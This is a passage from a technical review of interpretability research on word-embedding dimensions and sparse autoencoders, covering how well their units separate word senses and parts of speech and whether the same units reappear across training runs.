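In the word intrusion test, people found the intruder for 75.3% of the columns, about the same as for SPINE. The columns are easy to read, but they often don't match dictionary senses. "Star" has separate columns for *Star Trek*, *Star Wars*, astronomy and hotels. "Apple" has one for iPods, one for Mac computers and one for fruit, although the first two concern the same company. The second-strongest column for "bat" is about cigarettes, presumably because in lower-case text the animal is spelled the same as BAT, the abbreviation for British American Tobacco.

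The senses described by Panigrahi and colleagues are therefore closer to topics in which the word appears. The three strongest columns for "cell" are all about biology or medicine, while the prison column ranks tenth and the mobile phone column fifteenth. The columns are also broad. There are 255,434 words with up to 75 entries each, so the average column may be active for about 8,500 words.

The zeros become useful when the word appears in a sentence. The program starts with the word's topics and repeatedly multiplies their weights to fit the other words in the sentence. Multiplication can't change a zero, so the result can only include topics that the word already has. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this by sorting sets of about 40 short texts, each set sharing an ambiguous word, by the sense of that word. With five groups per word, their method had an F-score of 47.3, against 46.4 for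 Arora and colleagues' atoms. On a second measure, which rewards groups that each contain a single sense, their method scored 13.7 and the atoms 11.5.

### Does an autoencoder unit separate senses?

A language model gives a word a new vector in every sentence, so different units of a sparse autoencoder can respond to its different senses. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half the meaning differs, as when one of the sentences is about astronauts walking in outer space. For each pair, they checked whether the same unit had the highest value for the word in both sentences.

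The results for three publicly available autoencoders were:

| Language model | Same top unit when the meaning is the same | Same top unit when the meaning differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate. For Pythia and Gemma, the top unit was hardly more likely to stay the same when the word's meaning stayed the same than when it changed. Even for GPT-2, most pairs with different meanings had the same top unit, so that unit often seems to respond to the word itself. This fits the lexical units that Clavié and colleagues found in text-search models, such as one that responds to "bridge" in any context.

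The test considers only the strongest of the many active units, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. Weaker units could still separate the senses. When they compared whole codes for words with different meanings, the codes were farther apart than the model's original vectors. Interpreting this result would require the same comparison for words with the same meaning, because sparse codes may be farther apart in general.

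In their own autoencoders for GPT-2, the top units separated word meanings better from about layer 6 of 12 onwards. Units from early layers, which are closest to a table of word vectors, are therefore the least suited to telling senses apart.

They also ranked autoencoders with an absolute-value penalty above those with a top-k rule, using an F-score that rewards finding pairs with the same meaning. An autoencoder whose top unit never changed would score 0.67, above the 0.60 for Gemma, so the F-score is a poor measure of how well units separate senses.

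### Separate axes for verbs, nouns and adjectives

Some ambiguity is grammatical, as with "run" the verb and "run" the noun. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained skip-gram on Wikipedia text automatically tagged for part of speech, so the two uses of "run" got separate vectors. The tagging improved agreement with human ratings of verb similarity at every number of dimensions they tried, but made little difference on their main test for nouns.

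They then asked whether the parts of speech have their own directions in the 300-column table. They reduced the table to 100 columns with PCA, in one version with the same axes for all words and in another with separate axes for each part of speech. In both, each word counted as often as it occurs in the text. These are the correlations with human similarity ratings for a context window of one word:

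| | Full table, 300 columns | Shared axes, 100 columns | Separate axes, 100 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.371 | 0.289 | 0.339 |
| Adjectives | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.517 |
| Nouns | 0.469 | 0.374 | 0.431 |

Separate axes preserved much more of the similarity between verbs and between adjectives. For nouns, the advantage almost disappeared when every word counted once (0.412 against 0.406), so most of it came from the weighting.

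Xue and colleagues also measured how much the leading 100 directions of different word groups overlap, on a scale where random directions would score 0.33. Two random halves of the same part of speech scored between 0.55 and 0.65, while two different parts of speech scored between 0.22 and 0.50. Each part of speech therefore has some directions of its own, though verbs, adjectives and adverbs share many.

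One set of columns for the whole vocabulary thus has to represent distinctions that matter mainly within one part of speech. Templeton found a related problem in 2020, when every column carried grammatical information unless the program removed it first. But separating the parts of speech completely makes it harder to match related words across them. Xue and colleagues tested how well they could use a verb's vector to find a noun derived from it, such as "decision" for "decide". On a scale where 1 means that the right noun always comes first, the full table scored 0.479, shared axes 0.401 and separate axes 0.245.

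They also checked whether a word's ten nearest neighbours belong to the same WordNet supersense. For frequent nouns, 48.4% of neighbours did with separate axes, compared with 46.1% with shared axes and 47.7% with the full table. They assigned each word the supersense of the first sense WordNet lists for it, and they warn that this is misleading for words with several meanings. For example, the first sense of "follow" is classed as motion, so its five nearest neighbours in the full table, "precede, coincide, culminate, result, prompt", all count as errors, even though they fit the sense in which one event follows another.

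A column that grouped "follow" with "precede" and "result" would lose points in the same way. QVEC largely avoids this problem because it divides each word among several supersenses instead of assigning it to only one.

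## Would a second training run find the same dimensions?

Nearly all the scores described so far come from a single table. Training starts from random numbers that change with the random seed. Suppose one run produces a column whose active words are copper, zinc, tin and other metals. If a second run on the same text produces no such column, the label "metals" describes the first run and not the vocabulary, even if the column has high precision and recall. If the second run does produce a metals column, it is just as useful in a different position, such as column 340 instead of column 12.

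### What theory guarantees

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique up to order and scale. No theorem can guarantee more, because reordering or rescaling a dictionary's elements doesn't affect how well it rebuilds the vectors.

Uniqueness theorems for sparse coding assume that each vector is a weighted sum of at most k atoms from some true dictionary, plus a little noise. Under two conditions, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the vectors from k atoms each must contain the same atoms, with an error proportional to the noise. First, different codes with at most k active entries must never give the same vector, which requires every set of 2k atoms to be linearly independent. Second, each atom must occur in several combinations that have no other atom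 in common, with many examples of each combination.

Faruqui and colleagues' sparse version of GloVe fails the independence condition. Vectors of 300 numbers can't have more than 300 independent atoms, so k could be at most 150, but the average word has about 270 active atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar also prove a version that checks only some combinations of atoms, but it doesn't help here because two unrelated words would together use about 500 atoms, which is still more than 300.

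Arora and colleagues allowed only five atoms per word, so any ten of their 2,000 atoms would have to be independent, which is plausible. They have far too few words for the guarantee, however. With m atoms, it needs

N = m(k − 1) C(m, k) + m

suitably chosen vectors, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k atoms out of m. For m = 2,000 and k = 5, N is about 2 × 10¹⁸, and even a large vocabulary has only a few hundred thousand words. This number is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, a small fraction of it was usually enough.

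A taxonomy violates the variety condition. If every word that uses a "labrador" atom also uses a "dog" atom, the data don't determine how to divide the vector between them. Even when the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it.

Peng and colleagues proved a related result that covers other dictionaries of any size. If an exact sparse dictionary exists and the data are varied enough, no other dictionary can reconstruct all the data with fewer active atoms per vector. A smaller dictionary can reconstruct all the data only by using at least twice as many active atoms for some vectors.

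### How to compare two runs

To compare two runs, researchers pair each atom with its closest counterpart in the other run and count the pairs whose cosine is above a threshold, usually 0.7. Here is an invented example with three atoms per run. Run 1 has metals (1, 0, 0), tools (0, 1, 0) and fruit (0, 0, 1), and the table gives the cosine of each with the atoms of run 2:

| | P = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Q = (0.6, −0.8, 0) | R = (0.28, 0, 0.96) |
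|---|---|---|---|
| metals | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| tools | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| fruit | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The best pairing is tools with P, fruit with R and metals with Q. Two of the three pairs pass the threshold, so the runs share 67% of their atoms and "metals" has no match. All three pairs would pass at a threshold of 0.5, but only fruit would at 0.85.

The example pairs each atom with a different counterpart. Letting several atoms share a counterpart hardly changed the results in the studies described below. The threshold for a match matters more. In Arora and colleagues' experience, people looking at the words near two directions find them alike when the directions' cosine is above 0.85 and quite different when it is below 0.5. A pair at 0.7 is therefore a doubtful case, and many published matches may be looser than "same" suggests.

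Cosines between atoms make sense only if both runs encode the same dense vectors. Retraining the embedding itself produces a table with different axes, so the comparison has to use each column's values for the words that both tables contain.

### Repeated runs on word vectors

Guillot and colleagues trained word2vec, SPINE and SINr ten times each and proposed stability as a further requirement for an interpretable embedding. On the MEN similarity test, the standard deviation of scores across runs was 0.002 for word2vec, 0.006 for SPINE and 0.0006 for SINr, against average scores of about 0.7. On a much smaller body of text, SPINE's standard deviation rose to 0.009. They regard even variation this small as a flaw. But similarity scores depend on whole vectors, so they could stay the same while every column changed. Şenel and colleagues' second GloVe run has the same limitation, because they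 compared totals for each category instead of matching columns between the runs.

Arora and colleagues did compare single atoms. They reran their sparse coding on the same word vectors from different random starts and found that a large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close counterpart in the other, though they give no percentage. When they pooled the atoms of both runs and merged the duplicates, the combined dictionary was about as large as the dictionary from one run. This is the best evidence that sparse coding of word vectors can give repeatable atoms, but it tests only the coding step, not retraining of the word vectors.

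ICA gave less encouraging results. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024, *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*) ran it ten times on each of three 300-column word embeddings, in English, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words per language. They grouped each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters and gave each cluster a quality index, the average correlation between its members minus their average correlation with all other components. A component that was the same in all ten runs would have an index close to 1. The index was above 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. The stable English components included "boat, sail, buoy", "nun, pope, monk" and "war, army, navy".

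By this standard, about 60% of the English components were not reliably repeatable, even though every run used the same embedding. Yamagiwa and colleagues' experiment had suggested better agreement, because scrambling the tables hardly changed how well ICA columns worked for translation. But translation accuracy could stay about the same even if many components were unstable, as long as it depended mostly on the stable ones. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* examines one component in models that embed whole texts. Eight ICA runs mostly agreed on that component, but in one case six runs found one version of it and the other two found another.

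Changing the training text can also remove a meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that "king" had a large weight on a "bedding" atom in GloVe vectors trained on a broad collection of web pages, where "king" is often a mattress size. The weight was missing in vectors trained on Wikipedia, where "king" occurs over 30 times as often with the top words of the "royal" atom as with those of the "bedding" atom. The label "bedding" would therefore be right for "king" only in the web-trained vectors, but its absence from the Wikipedia vectors would not be an error.

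None of these studies retrained the embedding, recoded it and then matched single columns between runs, so they don't fully answer the question for word embeddings.

### Repeated runs on language models

Much larger experiments have been run on the internal vectors of language models. Applying their results to word embeddings is an inference, because the data, the number of units and often the sparsity rule are different.

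Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of top-k autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder weights and its atom both matched the same unit in the other run with a cosine of at least 0.7. On the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 units were shared, and on Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 units were shared. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a run's units appeared in none of the other eight.

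Many unshared units were easy to interpret. An automatic labeller described one as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting the unit's activity. Yet the unit's closest counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10, so a good label is not evidence that a unit will reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found an even clearer case in autoencoders trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, where labels could still score highly but hardly any units were repeatable.

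In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the normal GPT-2 and estimated how likely each unit was to reappear in another run. They call a unit stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. The sparsity rule made a large difference:

| Sparsity rule | Active units per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
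|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| Top-k | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |

This is fairly encouraging for word tables, because NNSE and Faruqui and colleagues' method both use the absolute-value penalty. However, the penalty's stability came with poorer reconstruction.

The unstable units were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable units, which more often represented phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings. If word embeddings behave the same way, the dimensions most likely to disappear in a second run are those that matter least for semantic categories.

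More training helps up to a point. The unstable share in the GPT-2 experiment fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They compared each autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a reference version trained on 500 million token vectors, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared unit:

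| Token vectors used | Shared units, absolute-value penalty | Shared units, top-k by batch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's long before the units resembled the reference's units. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct equally well with largely different units, so a low reconstruction error is little evidence that a column is repeatable. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching units have the same index in both runs. This would be very unlikely with different random starts, so the runs probably shared one. Agreement between runs with different seeds could be even lower.

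Ghosh and colleagues also list four conditions under which more data would eventually lead to the same units. The runs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the same population, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of its units. More data directly helps only with sampling. If several dictionaries are equally good, separate runs can still find different ones, however much text they use.

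SPINE had only 15 word vectors per unit, while the smallest run in the Gemma experiment had at least 76 token vectors per unit. A larger vocabulary would help, but most of the added words would be rare and have less reliable vectors.

Which units will reappear is partly predictable from a single run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three top-k autoencoders on Pythia 70M for each of three values of k. After a billion tokens, 64% of units had a match in both other runs with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256. (With k = 256, most units were almost never active.)

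The best single predictor of a unit's stability was crowding, its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. In a pair of one stable and one unstable unit, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Ranking the pair by how often each unit was active was right 61% of the time, and combining six such measures was right 87% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated units to be more stable, because every run would have to find an isolated direction but could rotate those in a crowded region. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run devotes many units to. In a word table, this would make a column with several close neighbours safer to label than one with none.

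### Stable subspaces with unstable axes

The three-atom example shows that a category can still be recovered from a run that has no column for it. Metals is 0.83P + 0.83Q, and tools is 0.63P − 0.63Q, so both runs cover the same plane with different axes. A classifier that combines P and Q can find the metals in run 2 as well as the metals column does in run 1. If the words in this plane all pointed exactly along metals or tools, a sparsity penalty would favour run 1, because a metal word has a penalty of 1 there and 1.67 in run 2. If the words point in many directions, there may be no clearly best pair of axes, and the random seed can determine which pair a run finds.

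Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They made each vector of 32 numbers by adding eight features from a list of 100. Eighty of the features had general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 features almost every time, but units for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Similarly, in GPT-2, the main directions covered by one run's unstable units accounted for most of the variation among another run's. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable units spread over about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. Finding that two runs share such a large subspace does not show that metals have a small subspace of their own. The researchers also note that their artificial data show only that this mechanism can cause instability, not that it explains every unstable unit.

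A shared subspace could also produce misleading matches, since a crowded region might contain an atom with a cosine above 0.7 that stands for something else. Lim and colleagues tested this by checking whether matched units were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched units and at most 0.03 for the second-closest unit, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Most of their stable units therefore seem to be the same in each run.

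When ICA on word vectors produces several components with nearly bell-shaped distributions, any rotation among them is about equally good. This may be why so many of the components in Li and colleagues' experiment failed to repeat.

If different training runs reproduce only the subspace, the label "metals" applies to a group of columns and a rule for combining them. One can still measure the precision and recall of the combination, but those of a single column would depend on the random seed.

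### Larger dictionaries

A dictionary with too many atoms weakens the theoretical guarantee. Suppose that the true dictionary has m atoms, each of which occurs in r of the required combinations, and that someone trains a dictionary with m′ atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem then guarantees the recovery of only

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the true atoms. With m = 2,000 and r = 5, training 2,100 atoms guarantees 1,600 of them, and training 2,500 guarantees none. Arora and colleagues used the overlap between runs to choose their number of atoms for word vectors.

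In experiments on language models, Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their units between seeds. Peng and colleagues found that, for their text-embedding models, about 70% of the units in an autoencoder with 4,096 units had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 units. These results are compatible because the first percentage is out of all the units in each autoencoder, however large, while the second is always out of 4,096. If the same 3,000 common features always reappeared and no others did, two runs with 4,096 units would share 73% of their units and two runs with 131,072 would share only 2%. Peng and colleagues did find that the units active most often were the most likely to persist. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text matched on 26% to 59% of their units, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

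A larger dictionary can also split a category across several columns, and each run may split it differently. For example, one run might have one column for gold, silver and platinum and another for iron, copper and zinc, while a second run might separate the metals used in coins from the rest. No column would match between the runs, but in each run the two columns together would cover the same six metals.

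Zhang and colleagues, who used a 1,000-atom dictionary for GloVe, dealt with such overlaps by grouping atoms that tended to be active for the same words. They used the groups to restrict the answers to analogies. In a gender analogy, for example, the answer had to have a higher value on the "female" group than the male words did. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0%. They didn't test whether the groups were more repeatable than single atoms, but a group depends less on exactly how a training run separates the atoms within it.
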